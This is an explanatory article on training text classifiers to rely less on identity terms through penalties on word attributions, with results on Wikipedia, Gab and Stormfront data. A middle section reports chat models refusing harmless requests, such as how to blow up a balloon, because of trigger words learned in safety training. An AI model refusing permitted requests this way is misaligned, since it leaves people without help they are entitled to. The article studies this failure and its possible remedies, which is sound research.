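# Training classifiers not to rely on identity and trigger words, and whether the same penalties could reduce keyword refusals

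## Why classifiers react to group names and chat models to alarming words

Explanation regularization is a way of training a text classifier to give certain words less weight in its decisions. Researchers have applied it to hate speech detectors, which often flag harmless posts because they mention Muslims or gay people. Chat models show a similar fault when they decline to explain how to blow up a balloon. Both faults probably start in training data where a word and a label often appear together, so a remedy for hate speech detectors might also work on chat models.

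### Scores, thresholds and losses

A text classifier sorts texts into fixed categories, here "hateful" and "not hateful". For each text it computes a raw number per category, called a logit. With two categories, only the difference between the logits matters, and "score" below means the "hateful" logit minus the "not hateful" logit. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the score into the classifier's probability that the text is hateful, so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 1.2 means 77%.

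Whoever runs the classifier then picks a threshold and flags everything above it. A harmless text above the threshold is a false positive, and a hateful text below it is a false negative. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services in *Lost in Moderation*, including Perspective API, the toxicity scorer of Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. On a benchmark of veiled, mostly machine-written hate, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. A lower threshold would have caught more, since a random hateful text had an 83% chance of scoring above a random harmless one (the AUC). But if "I am a gay man" scores higher than a real insult, no threshold can flag the insult without also flagging the harmless sentence.

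Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is, and that measure is the loss. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label: 0.11 if it gave 90%, 2.3 if it gave 10%. Training adjusts the network's weights, a little at a time, to bring the average loss down. Designers who want something besides correct labels can add it to the sum:

total loss = task loss + α × penalty

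The penalty grows with whatever the designer wants less of, and α sets how much it counts relative to the task. If α is too small, the penalty has no effect, and if α is too large, the penalty falls but the model gets worse at its task. Adding such a penalty is called regularization. Explanation regularization penalizes the measured influence of chosen words.

### How a group name comes to stand for hate

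Hate is rare in ordinary text. If one post in a thousand were hateful, annotators who read 10,000 random posts would find about ten examples, far too few to train on. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) describes how dataset builders therefore search by keyword or collect text from places where hate is common. The paper's own two training sets came from such places. One held 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the "alt-right", of which annotators had marked 2,027 as hateful. The other held 7,896 sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, 1,059 of them hateful.

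On forums like these, people who mention Muslims are often attacking them, and many of the harmless posts are about something else. The word "Muslim" alone therefore predicts the label fairly well within the collection. A network can reduce its loss quickly by raising its score whenever the word appears. After that, training puts little pressure on it to learn what contempt or a threat looks like. BERT, a Google language model that researchers of the time adapted for most such tasks, learned this shortcut when Kennedy and colleagues trained it on Gab posts. It classed as hateful both a Gab post that called black people the most backward race and a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred that was "black against black". Kennedy and colleagues then collected 12,500 *Times* articles that contained one of 25 group names and assumed that none was hateful, apart from quotations. The classifier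 flagged about 22% of them.

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018), from a team at Jigsaw, gave the first clear measurement of the problem for toxicity classifiers. The team trained a convolutional network, an older design than BERT, on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. It gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to statements such as "I am a gay man". The Wikipedia data was skewed, as the Gab data was. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments. In the test sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, these rounded figures imply that more than half of all comments with the word "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58). The skew varied a lot between identity terms, the words that name a social group. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as overall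 and "muslim" twice as common, while "black" was barely over-represented and "feminist" not at all.

An ordinary test set hides this fault, because so few comments contain any one identity term. So Dixon and colleagues wrote templates, some harmless ("I am a ... person, ask me anything") and some toxic ("I hate all ..."), and slotted identity terms into them to make 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. For each term t they computed the false positive rate FPR_t, compared it with the rate FPR over the whole set, and added up the gaps:

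Σ_t |FPR − FPR_t|

A classifier with the same false positive rate for every group would score zero, and theirs scored 74.13. They then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were harmless, to the training data. They chose the passages so that, at each comment length, text containing each skewed term was toxic about as often as text in the dataset as a whole. This cut the score by 29%, to 52.94, while adding 4,620 random passages instead raised it slightly, to 77.72. With the chosen passages, AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959.

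Adding harmless text for each listed term partly fixes the problem, but this was shown on sentences much tidier than those on a talk page. It also requires enough harmless text for every term, and a shortage of such text caused the problem in the first place. A penalty in the loss needs no new data, which is a good part of its appeal.

Classifiers newer than the 2018 models still have this fault. Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to their five services during 2024 and found that the services still often rely on identity terms such as "black". In one test of 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's text moderation service called 385 toxic. Jigsaw's Perspective API will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Platforms are turning to large language models that read a moderation policy in plain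 language. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight of these, with Perspective as a baseline, on 300 posts containing slurs that the insulted groups also use among themselves. No system reliably agreed with annotators from those groups. Slurs are harder to judge than group names, and a model can misjudge one without fixating on the word. Still, replacing the classifier with a chat model has not solved the problem of context.

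### Attribution and reliance

To penalize a word's influence, we first have to measure it. An attribution is a number that measures how much one input word contributed to a model's output, according to a stated method. The easiest method to understand is occlusion, in which we blank out the word, run the classifier again and record how far the score falls. The figures below are invented for illustration. Suppose a classifier gives the sentence "My Muslim neighbour baked us bread" a score of 1.2.

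| Word blanked out | Score without it | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| My | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| Muslim | −1.9 | 3.1 |
| neighbour | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| baked | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| us | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| bread | 1.3 | −0.1 |

Removing "Muslim" lowers the probability of hate from 77% to 13%, and no other word makes much difference. Kennedy and colleagues square the attribution of every listed word in the sentence, add up the squares and multiply by α. With α at 0.1, the attribution of 3.1 for "Muslim" adds 0.1 × 3.1², or 0.96, to a task loss of 1.46. On this sentence, both terms discourage reliance on "Muslim", because the word caused the classifier's mistake. The penalty matters most on hateful posts, where relying on "Muslim" gives the right answer and the task loss alone would encourage more of it. There the two terms conflict, and the model has to find evidence in the rest of the post.

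Reliance, by contrast, is how much the output actually depends on the word. Researchers can test it by changing the word and checking whether the decision changes, for instance by replacing "Muslim" with "Christian". To test reliance in their audit, Hartmann and colleagues built 34 neutral pairs of group terms and swapped one for the other while holding the rest of the sentence constant. They also measured attribution with SHAP values, which average a word's contribution over many combinations of present and absent words.

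Occlusion is a borderline case because it also changes the input. But people don't write sentences with blanks in them, so the model's score for one may be a poor guide to how it scores real sentences. Blanking one word at a time also understates the effect of words that duplicate each other. For example, a classifier may raise its score for "He is Muslim and prays at the mosque" if it finds either "Muslim" or "mosque". Blanking one leaves the score high because the other is still there, so both words get small attributions even though the classifier is deciding entirely by religion.

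The penalty applies to a word's attribution score, but a moderator wants the classifier to rely less on the word itself. Training can lower the total loss either by making the word unimportant to the decision or by shrinking the score while leaving the decision mostly unchanged.

### The same error in chat models

A chat model decides whether to answer each request, much as a classifier decides how to label a post. Developers shape that decision through safety training, which fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. A false refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. A keyword refusal is a false refusal triggered by a particular word in the request.

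In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. The answers to the harmful requests opened with a stock refusal and then gave a reason. The fine-tuned model refused to answer "How do I blow up a house?", but it also refused to answer "How do I blow up a balloon?" and recommended caution when handling balloons.

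The comparison with hate speech classifiers goes back to Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023). Their test set, *XSTest*, combines safe prompts that sound unsafe ("kill a Python process") with unsafe counterparts ("kill a person"). They blamed refusals of the safe prompts on "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words, and cited the work of Dixon and of Kennedy as precedent. They guessed that words like "killing" had occurred mostly in unsafe requests in the safety data for Meta's Llama 2, but they could not check because Meta had not published the data. They also named regularization among the techniques that might help.

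Kim and Kim later tested the mechanism directly. They took 256 harmful requests, each built around one of five words (drug, kill, money, steal, shoot), and trained five versions of the model. In each version's training data, the answers to requests with one chosen word, about 51 of them, began with a stock refusal, and the other answers only explained why the request was harmful. They then asked every version 50 harmless questions per word. The share of "shoot" questions answered fell from 88% to 72% when "shoot" was the chosen word, and stayed at 88% or above when another word was. "Steal" and "drug" showed much the same pattern. The effect for "kill" was three questions out of 50. The "money" result is less clear than Kim and Kim suggest, because compliance fell from 60% to 42% whichever other word was chosen, and only slightly further, to 36%, when "money" was. So pairing a word with refusal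 does produce keyword refusals, though a moderate number at this scale.

Ordinary phrasing can trigger refusals too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of harmful training requests, so that a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one to open it legally. A version of Llama 3 with little tendency to refuse turned down 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests before safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone. It still refused 71% when refusals had only a fifth of the weight in the loss and ordinary helpful answers had the rest. Even a phrase like "Can you help me" can become associated with refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) suggests this happens because the model's internal measure of similarity between toxic prompts and merely toxic-looking ones stays high throughout safety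 training, so what the model learns about the first kind spreads to the second.

The chat model therefore closely resembles the classifier, but it has no "refuse" score that the penalty could attribute to words. It produces only text, in which a refusal can take many forms. For measurement, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses one possible substitute, the total probability that the model gives to a fixed list of refusal sentences.

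Making a model ignore these words doesn't work either. Deleting group names makes a hate speech classifier miss more hate, and a chat model that ignored "blow up" could not tell a question about demolition from one about a party. Kennedy and colleagues argued that a model should match a group name with the right context instead of ignoring it, and the same applies to "kill" and "shoot". The question is whether training can stop a model from deciding by a given word while leaving it able to use that word in context.

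## Penalizing the gradient on forbidden inputs

Occlusion measures a word's influence by making a large change to the text, while a gradient measures it using a tiny change. The gradient of a model's output with respect to one input number is the rate at which the output changes when that number rises slightly and everything else stays the same. Training software already computes gradients for a network's weights, and carrying the calculation one step further back gives them for all the inputs at once. This is fast enough to do for every example at every training step. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) reports that a gradient explanation of a document represented by 5,000 numbers took half a millisecond on a laptop, compared with 2.6 seconds for LIME, a method that reruns the model on many altered copies of the input. The paper then includes the gradient in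 the training loss.

### The three-part loss

Suppose the training set has N examples, each a row of D numbers such as pixel values or word counts. An annotator fills in a second grid of the same shape, the annotation matrix A. The entry A_nd is 1 if input d should not influence the decision on example n, and 0 otherwise. The loss is

L = − Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log p_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

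Here p_nk is the model's probability for class k on example n, y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and the θ_i are the network's weights. Ross and colleagues call the three terms "right answers", "right reasons" and "regular". The right-answers term is the ordinary task loss. The right-reasons term sums the log probabilities over the classes, takes the gradient of that sum with respect to each input, and squares it wherever A is 1, so λ₁ has the same role as α. The regular term is weight decay, a small penalty on the size of every weight.

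If A is all zeros, the middle term disappears. If A is all ones, the term makes the model less sensitive to its inputs in general, an approach Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun used in 1992 to make networks generalize better. A can also mix zeros and ones and differ between examples, so an annotator can forbid one corner of one image and allow the same corner in the next.

Training could also have pushed up the gradients on inputs that annotators marked as relevant. Ross and colleagues decided against this because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be. A model that is already sure of its answer should also barely react to small changes, even in inputs that matter. *ToxiTrace* (2026), a method for training detectors of toxic Chinese text, pushes gradients on harmless words below the 15th percentile for the sentence and pushes gradients on toxic words up, with a cap to stop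 them from exploding.

Ross and colleagues penalized the gradient on the marked inputs instead of deleting them. Annotations can be wrong, and the model can still use a penalized input if the task requires it.

The usual way to choose λ₁, trying several values and keeping the one that scores best on held-out validation data, can fail. If that data contains the same misleading pattern as the training data, a model that exploits the pattern will score better than one that ignores it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size, which in most of their experiments meant a value of 1,000. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with λ₁ far too high the network did no better than guessing.

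Training on this loss also takes a second differentiation. The loss contains a gradient with respect to the inputs, so training must also compute how that gradient changes with each weight. The software records the backward pass that produced the input gradient, as if it were part of the network, and runs a second backward pass through the record. Researchers call this double backpropagation. As *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains, it never builds the full table of second derivatives, which would be enormous. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) avoids the second differentiation. It moves the input slightly in the direction of the gradient and penalizes the resulting change in the loss, which was considerably more efficient on large networks.

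Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, so their gradients jump whenever a unit switches on or off. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, describes the resulting discontinuous loss surface and argues that the jumps do little harm in practice. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* derives that a plain gradient penalty does not update the biases, the constants that units add to their inputs. The penalty can shrink the weights along paths that are switched on, but it gives the network no training signal to switch a path off when a forbidden word appears.

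### A two-class case worked by hand

Take a hate speech classifier with no hidden layers. The input x_i is 1 if word i occurs in the text and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is w·x, the sum of the weights of the words that occur. Let w be the weight of "Muslim" and p the probability of hate. As the input for "Muslim" rises, log p rises at the rate w(1 − p) and log(1 − p) falls at the rate wp. The gradient of their sum is

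w(1 − p) − wp = w(1 − 2p)

and the penalty is w²(1 − 2p)². With w = 2 and p = 0.9, that comes to 4 × 0.64 = 2.56. With p = 0.5 it is zero, whatever the weight.

The penalty can be zero even when the model relies on a forbidden word. Say a harmless post containing "Muslim" gets a 50% probability of being harmful, and would get 12% without the word. The penalty is still zero, because at 50% the rise in one class's log probability cancels the fall in the other's. With ten classes, the penalty is also zero when the model gives all ten equal probability.

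Training can therefore reduce the penalty by shrinking w or by moving p towards 0.5. Suppose the post at 90% also contains an insult. The derivative of the penalty is 3.71 with respect to the weight of "Muslim" and 1.15 with respect to the weight of the insult. At each training step, the penalty therefore also pushes the insult's weight down, about a third as hard, even though the classifier should use the insult as evidence. The task loss counteracts this on hateful posts, and the penalty stops affecting the insult's weight once w reaches zero.

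In his master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross (2018) found that image classifiers trained with a related penalty on all inputs did make less confident predictions. They gave higher probabilities to the classes they did not choose than ordinary models did.

A penalty on the gradient of the raw score would be w² = 4 for every text that contains the word, however confident the model is, so it is weight decay applied to that one word. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) derives the corresponding result for linear regression, where penalizing the input gradient only strengthens weight decay, which statisticians call the ridge penalty.

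The raw-score penalty no longer vanishes at 50%, but a linear model still can't adjust a word's effect to its context. If "Muslim" adds 2 to the score of a threat, it also adds 2 to the score of a sentence about baking bread, and training can only lower the effect in both. In a network with hidden layers, the word's effect can differ between sentences. The penalty then acts on the slope at each training text separately, and Ross compares the version that covers all inputs to ridge regression on the model's local linear approximation.

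### Toy images and decoy digits

Ross and colleagues first tested the loss on 5 × 5 pixel images in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels were the same colour and the three top-middle pixels were all different colours. In the other class, neither was true. A network could therefore classify every image correctly using either rule. Across random restarts, it always learned the corner rule.

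Penalizing the gradient on the corners made the network learn the other rule, but this took about 1,000 annotated examples, 5% of the dataset. When Ross and colleagues put annotated examples into every batch, 50 were enough. At intermediate values of λ₁ and numbers of annotations, the network used a mixture of the two rules.

Annotations could also reduce the need for training data. When every pixel except the corners was penalized, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a penalty. Penalizing the corners instead lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough, perhaps because the top-middle rule is harder to learn.

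Decoy MNIST is a harder test. Ross and colleagues added a 4 × 4 grey patch to a random corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training images, the shade of grey depended on the digit (255 − 25y for digit y), and in the test images it was random. An unpenalized network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% on the test. They report that with the patches marked in A, test accuracy matched the 96% that the same network achieved on ordinary MNIST, though they show this only in a chart, without an exact number. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) repeated the test with a different network, and the penalty raised accuracy from 60.1% to 99.0%.

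The gradient penalty can clearly change which features a network relies on. But as Rieger and colleagues note, the patches always sit in the corners and are not entangled with anything else in the image. A network can ignore them without losing useful information, whereas a group name in a hateful post is informative.

### Find-another-explanation

For cases where nobody knows beforehand which inputs will mislead the model, Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called find-another-explanation. They first train a model without annotations, then mark in A each input whose gradient is at least some fraction, often 0.67, of the largest one. The next model has to rely on other inputs, and those with the largest gradients are also added to A. They repeat this until accuracy falls or the gradients stop changing. A person then inspects the models and picks the one with the most sensible reasons.

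On the colour images, the second model learned the top-middle rule without any help, and the third, with both rules forbidden, did no better than chance. On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition restored normal accuracy, although by the last round the network was using the patches again in some cases. Ross and colleagues had weaker results on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, where the words with the largest gradients changed from round to round while test accuracy went up and down.

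The 2017 paper claimed that when the procedure stops, it has covered every possible model. Ross withdrew the claim in his thesis and gave a simple counterexample, in which one class lies in the upper right of a plane and the other in the lower left. Either coordinate alone separates them perfectly, but the first network learns a diagonal boundary that uses both. The procedure then marks both as forbidden, which leaves the next model nothing to use. He fixed this by training two models together and penalizing them for gradients that point the same way.

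Hate speech would probably cause the same problem. If a classifier relies on both a group name and an insult, the procedure would mark both, and the next model would be trained not to rely on the insult either. Using a list of identity terms avoids this.

### From pixels to word vectors

A text network replaces each word with an embedding, a list of perhaps 128 numbers that it learns during training. The gradient for one word also has 128 numbers, and no annotator could decide which of them to forbid. Researchers therefore mark the whole word and reduce its gradient to one attribution, for instance by taking the Euclidean norm. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) applies this approach to language models by penalizing the size of the loss gradient on the embeddings of listed misleading words.

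The gradient describes the effect of tiny shifts in the embedding, and a tiny shift doesn't turn "Muslim" into "Christian" or any other word. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* deals with this by replacing words before taking the gradient. One variant replaces random words with others from the whole vocabulary, and another swaps the listed words among themselves.

Plain gradients also miss an input's influence once the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though increasing x from 0 caused the entire rise.

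Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input x′ and averages the gradient along the straight line to the real input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + u(x − x′))/∂x_i du

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. In general, the attributions of all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. For text, the baseline is usually an embedding of all zeros.

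The choice of attribution changes where the penalty is strongest. The table shows this for the linear classifier, with a word of weight 2, other words supplying the rest of the score, and a baseline text with a probability of 50%. The last column is the squared integrated gradient of the probability. A designer can rescale each column with λ, so only the pattern within a column matters.

| Probability of hate | Ross and colleagues' penalty | Raw-score gradient, squared | Integrated gradient, squared |
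|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 2.56 | 4 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 3.84 | 4 | 0.05 |

A penalty on integrated gradients has the strongest effect on borderline posts, where Ross and colleagues' penalty has none, and the weakest effect on posts the classifier is sure about.

### Integrated gradients on identity terms

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, applied this to the problem that Dixon and colleagues had measured at Jigsaw. Liu and Avci, who worked at Google, gave each word i an attribution a_i and a target t_i and added the squared distance to the loss:

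total loss = task loss + λ Σ_i (a_i − t_i)²

The attribution is the integrated gradient of the probability that the comment is toxic. For identity terms, the target is 0. For every other word, the target is the word's own attribution, so the difference is zero and the word adds nothing to the penalty.

A convolutional network was trained on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, 9.7% of them toxic. Without the penalty, it gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. With the penalty, it gave them 0.141 and 0.144.

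The next table compares the methods they tried. F1, which combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that get flagged, is measured on ordinary Wikipedia comments. The other columns are measured on template sentences like those of Dixon and colleagues. The gaps are summed over identity terms, as theirs were, and are reported here for false negatives as well as false positives.

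| Training | F1, Wikipedia | AUC, templates | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Comments with identity terms count tenfold | 0.739 | 0.850 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| Identity terms replaced by one placeholder | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attribution penalty | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Penalty added to a finished classifier | 0.720 | 0.925 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

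The placeholder hides which group a comment mentions, so the classifier's gaps are zero by construction, but its F1 is much lower. The penalty removes nearly all of the gap without hurting F1. Adding it to an already trained classifier for two passes through the data did almost as well, which helps if the original training took a lot of compute. On the Wikipedia comments that contain identity terms, false positives fell from 1.1% to 0.8% of comments, while false negatives rose from 5.7% to 5.8%.

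I would not read too much into the near-zero gaps, though. 

The templates differ only in the identity term, so a classifier that ignores those terms gets a perfect result. Liu and Avci's penalty nearly produces such a classifier. At their chosen strength, λ = 10⁶, an attribution of 0.01 adds 100 to the loss. The average attribution of "gay" fell from 0.272 to 0.000. Liu and Avci acknowledge that their classifier also ignores identity terms used as insults, that a hand-written word list has the same drawbacks as a blacklist, and that the templates may carry their writers' biases.

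They also chose λ by F1 on held-out comments from the same Wikipedia data, the method Ross and colleagues had warned against. This still gave them a very strong penalty. Identity terms were apparently of little use to the classifier even on the skewed data, which may be why the penalty did not reduce accuracy.

The penalty increased training time from one minute to 30 when Liu and Avci approximated the integral with 50 steps. Using ten steps reduced this to six minutes. They also kept the penalty from updating the word embeddings directly, both to save time and to preserve the properties of integrated gradients. The embeddings still changed, because the task loss adapted them to the changed layers above. The nearest neighbours of "gay" had been swear words, but after training with the penalty they were mostly unrelated words.

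Targets can also be positive. A classifier trained with a target of 1 for a list of toxic words clearly beat the ordinary one with only 1% or 5% of the training data, but the advantage faded with more data. At those two sizes, however, a rule that flags any comment containing a listed word beat both classifiers.

*Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) still uses the squared penalty, averaged over flagged words, to help sentiment classifiers work on texts from a new domain. An optional second term pulls the model's internal representation of a text towards that of an altered copy, but the penalty worked best alone on the hardest transfers between domains.

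### Penalizing groups of inputs

Some misleading features cannot be located in any single input. Rieger and colleagues coloured the MNIST digits so that each digit had its own colour in training, then inverted the colours in the test. A network trained without a penalty scored 0.2%, compared with 10% for random guessing, because it relied entirely on colour. A network trained with Ross and colleagues' penalty also scored 0.2%, because each coloured pixel is part of the digit's shape, which leaves no region to forbid.

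Rieger and colleagues replaced the gradient with contextual decomposition, which works through the network layer by layer, splitting the model's output into a part β that comes from a chosen group of inputs and a part γ that comes from everything else. Their penalty is the absolute difference between β and a target, usually zero. For the coloured digits, they penalized only the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape, so the model could still use combinations of pixels to recognize shape. Accuracy rose to 31.0%, which is still poor, but no other method they tried got above chance.

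They also trained a network to recognize skin cancer from photographs. Coloured patches appeared in about half of the benign cases and none of the malignant ones. On test images without patches, F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.61 with their penalty and fell to 0.46 with the gradient penalty. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the gradient penalty, because memory limits forced them to run it with small batches and a low learning rate, and they could not search widely for better settings.

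To test the penalty on text, Rieger and colleagues planted misleading words in movie reviews. When "he" appeared only in negative training reviews and "she" only in positive ones, accuracy on unbiased test reviews with these pronouns was 64.2%, and the penalty raised it to 78.0%. When they planted a different meaningless word in each class, accuracy was 56.6% without the penalty and 75.4% with it. They give no score for a network trained on the untouched reviews, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy the penalty recovered.

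One of their experiments instead pushed a network to give race and its interactions more importance. The network was trained to predict reoffending on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the share the network wrongly predicted would reoffend fell from 47% to 39% for black defendants and from 22% to 20% for white defendants. Hiding race from the network gave 44% and 23%, respectively. The differences are not large compared with the variation between runs, but they fit the idea that a model sometimes needs a sensitive feature to treat people fairly.

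Contextual decomposition computes its attributions during the forward pass, so training needs no second differentiation. This helps most when a designer freezes a network's early layers and trains only the last few. When the whole network was trained on Decoy MNIST, contextual decomposition took 17.1 seconds per epoch, compared with 11.2 for the gradient penalty and 4.7 for no penalty, and it used more memory than either.

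The larger drawback is that every type of layer needs its own rule for splitting its output. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), which proposes a rival penalty, warns that this may make the method difficult or impossible to use on attention-based networks, which include BERT and today's chat models. Occlusion needs no such rules because it only reruns the model with a word masked.

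## Masking words and penalizing the change in score

The occlusion attribution of a word w in a text x is

φ(w) = s(x) − s(x \ w)

where s is the score and x \ w is the text with w masked. Kennedy and colleagues mask a word by putting padding tokens in its place, filler symbols that stand for no word. A penalty on φ avoids the second differentiation that gradient penalties need, because φ is just the difference between two scores.

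### Averaging over the neighbouring words

Plain occlusion measures a word's effect in one sentence, and that effect can depend on the other words. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, give the example of a film review containing "not interesting". Masking "interesting" makes the review less negative, so occlusion counts "interesting" as a negative word.

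Their method, sampling and occlusion (SOC), rewrites the words around w before masking it. To measure "very" in "The film is very interesting", a language model replaces the words next to "very" with others that could plausibly stand there. The classifier scores the new sentence twice, with "very" and with "very" masked. After K such rewrites, the attribution is the average difference:

φ(w) = (1/K) Σ_k [s(x_k) − s(x_k \ w)]

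Here x_k is the text after the k-th rewrite. Only words in a window of size N around w change.

To check the method, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge film reviews and compared each word's attribution with its weight in a simple linear model of the same reviews. The correlation was 0.63 for SOC and 0.22 for plain occlusion. For phrases that people had rated by hand, it was 0.66 and 0.41. On the task of identifying how two people or organizations in a sentence are related, the correlations were similar (0.80 and 0.76). High correlations mean that SOC recovers what words usually signal, which is not quite the same as what BERT uses.

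SOC still has to score text with a gap in it. Jin and colleagues also tried using the language model to fill the masked position, but found no evidence that this helped.

### The experiments on Gab and Stormfront

The Gab posts were a random sample from the network. At least three annotators labelled each post, according to *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* (Kennedy, 2022). To train the classifier, Kennedy and colleagues counted a post as hateful if its labels included "human degradation" or "calls for violence". In their Gab test set, 372 of the 1,586 posts (23%) were hateful, compared with 8% of the training posts. Precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, is therefore higher on this test set than it would be on Gab itself. A classifier with 70% precision on the test set would have about 40% at the 8% rate. The Stormfront test set had 1,998 sentences, of which 246 were hateful.

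To find words to penalize, they trained a logistic regression, a linear model, on word frequencies in the Gab posts. They then hand-picked 25 of the highest-weighted words, including "muslim", "jews", "gay", "women", "white", "religion" and "allah". For Stormfront, they kept the ten of these that also ranked high in a linear model of that data.

The *New York Times* test set holds 500 texts for each term. For the Stormfront classifiers, Kennedy and colleagues kept only the 5,000 texts with the ten terms. They could not publish the set because they do not own the rights. The one sample in *Official code release for ACL 2020 paper Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers* is a two-sentence passage about Islam in Saudi Arabia, so the "articles" are probably short extracts. Kennedy and colleagues count every text as harmless, so accuracy on this set is the share of texts that the classifier does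 not flag. A classifier that never flagged anything would score 100%, so the news accuracy means little without the results on hateful posts.

The obvious alternative to a penalty is to delete the listed words from all training and test texts. Kennedy and colleagues first tried this on the linear model, removing random subsets of the 25 terms. The more terms they removed, the fewer news texts the model flagged and the worse it detected hate. Removing all 25 raised accuracy on the news texts from 75.61% to 89.72% but lowered F1 on Gab from 59.60 to 53.37.

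For BERT they added the penalty to the loss:

L = L′ + α Σ_{w ∈ x ∩ S} φ(w)²

L′ is the task loss and S is the list of terms. They tried plain occlusion with α = 0.1, and SOC with α = 0.1 and α = 1.0. SOC used five rewrites and a window size of five during training, and 20 for both when they analysed finished models. They weighted hateful examples ten times as heavily as harmless ones on Gab and eight times on Stormfront, because hateful examples were rare.

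One pass through the Gab data took about 5 minutes for ordinary BERT, 12.6 minutes with the occlusion penalty and 19.6 minutes with SOC. Memory use rose by only 7%, from 9,095 to 9,725 MB. Liu and Avci's penalty on integrated gradients had slowed the training of a much smaller network by a factor of 30.

### Results over ten runs

Kennedy and colleagues trained each version of BERT ten times with different random starting points. The table gives the averages for Gab in percent, with standard deviations for the last two columns. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags.

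| Trained on Gab | Precision | Recall | F1 | News accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.87 | 66.83 | 67.91 ± 3.1 | 77.79 ± 4.8 |
| Word removal | 67.61 | 60.08 | 63.44 ± 3.1 | 89.78 ± 3.8 |
| Occlusion, α = 0.1 | 60.56 | 69.72 | 64.14 ± 3.2 | 89.43 ± 4.3 |
| SOC, α = 0.1 | 70.17 | 69.03 | 69.52 ± 1.3 | 83.16 ± 5.0 |
| SOC, α = 1.0 | 64.29 | 69.41 | 66.67 ± 2.5 | 90.06 ± 2.6 |

Word removal cut false positives on news from 22% to 10%, but the classifier then missed more hate. SOC with α = 1.0 did as well on news, and its F1 was about three points higher than word removal's. With α = 0.1, SOC had the best F1 of all, but it reduced false positives on news by less than half as much.

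With ten runs and these standard deviations, the 1.6-point F1 gap between BERT and the weaker SOC penalty is about 1.5 standard errors and could easily be chance. The 12-point gain in news accuracy with the stronger penalty is about seven standard errors, so it is much less likely to be chance.

On Stormfront there was less to fix, since ordinary BERT already left 92% of the news texts alone.

| Trained on Stormfront | Precision | Recall | F1 | News accuracy |
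|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.76 | 54.43 | 55.44 ± 2.9 | 92.29 ± 4.1 |
| Word removal | 53.16 | 57.03 | 54.60 ± 1.7 | 92.47 ± 3.4 |
| Occlusion, α = 0.1 | 57.47 | 51.10 | 53.82 ± 1.3 | 95.39 ± 2.3 |
| SOC, α = 0.1 | 57.29 | 54.27 | 55.55 ± 1.1 | 93.93 ± 3.6 |
| SOC, α = 1.0 | 56.05 | 54.35 | 54.97 ± 1.1 | 95.40 ± 2.0 |

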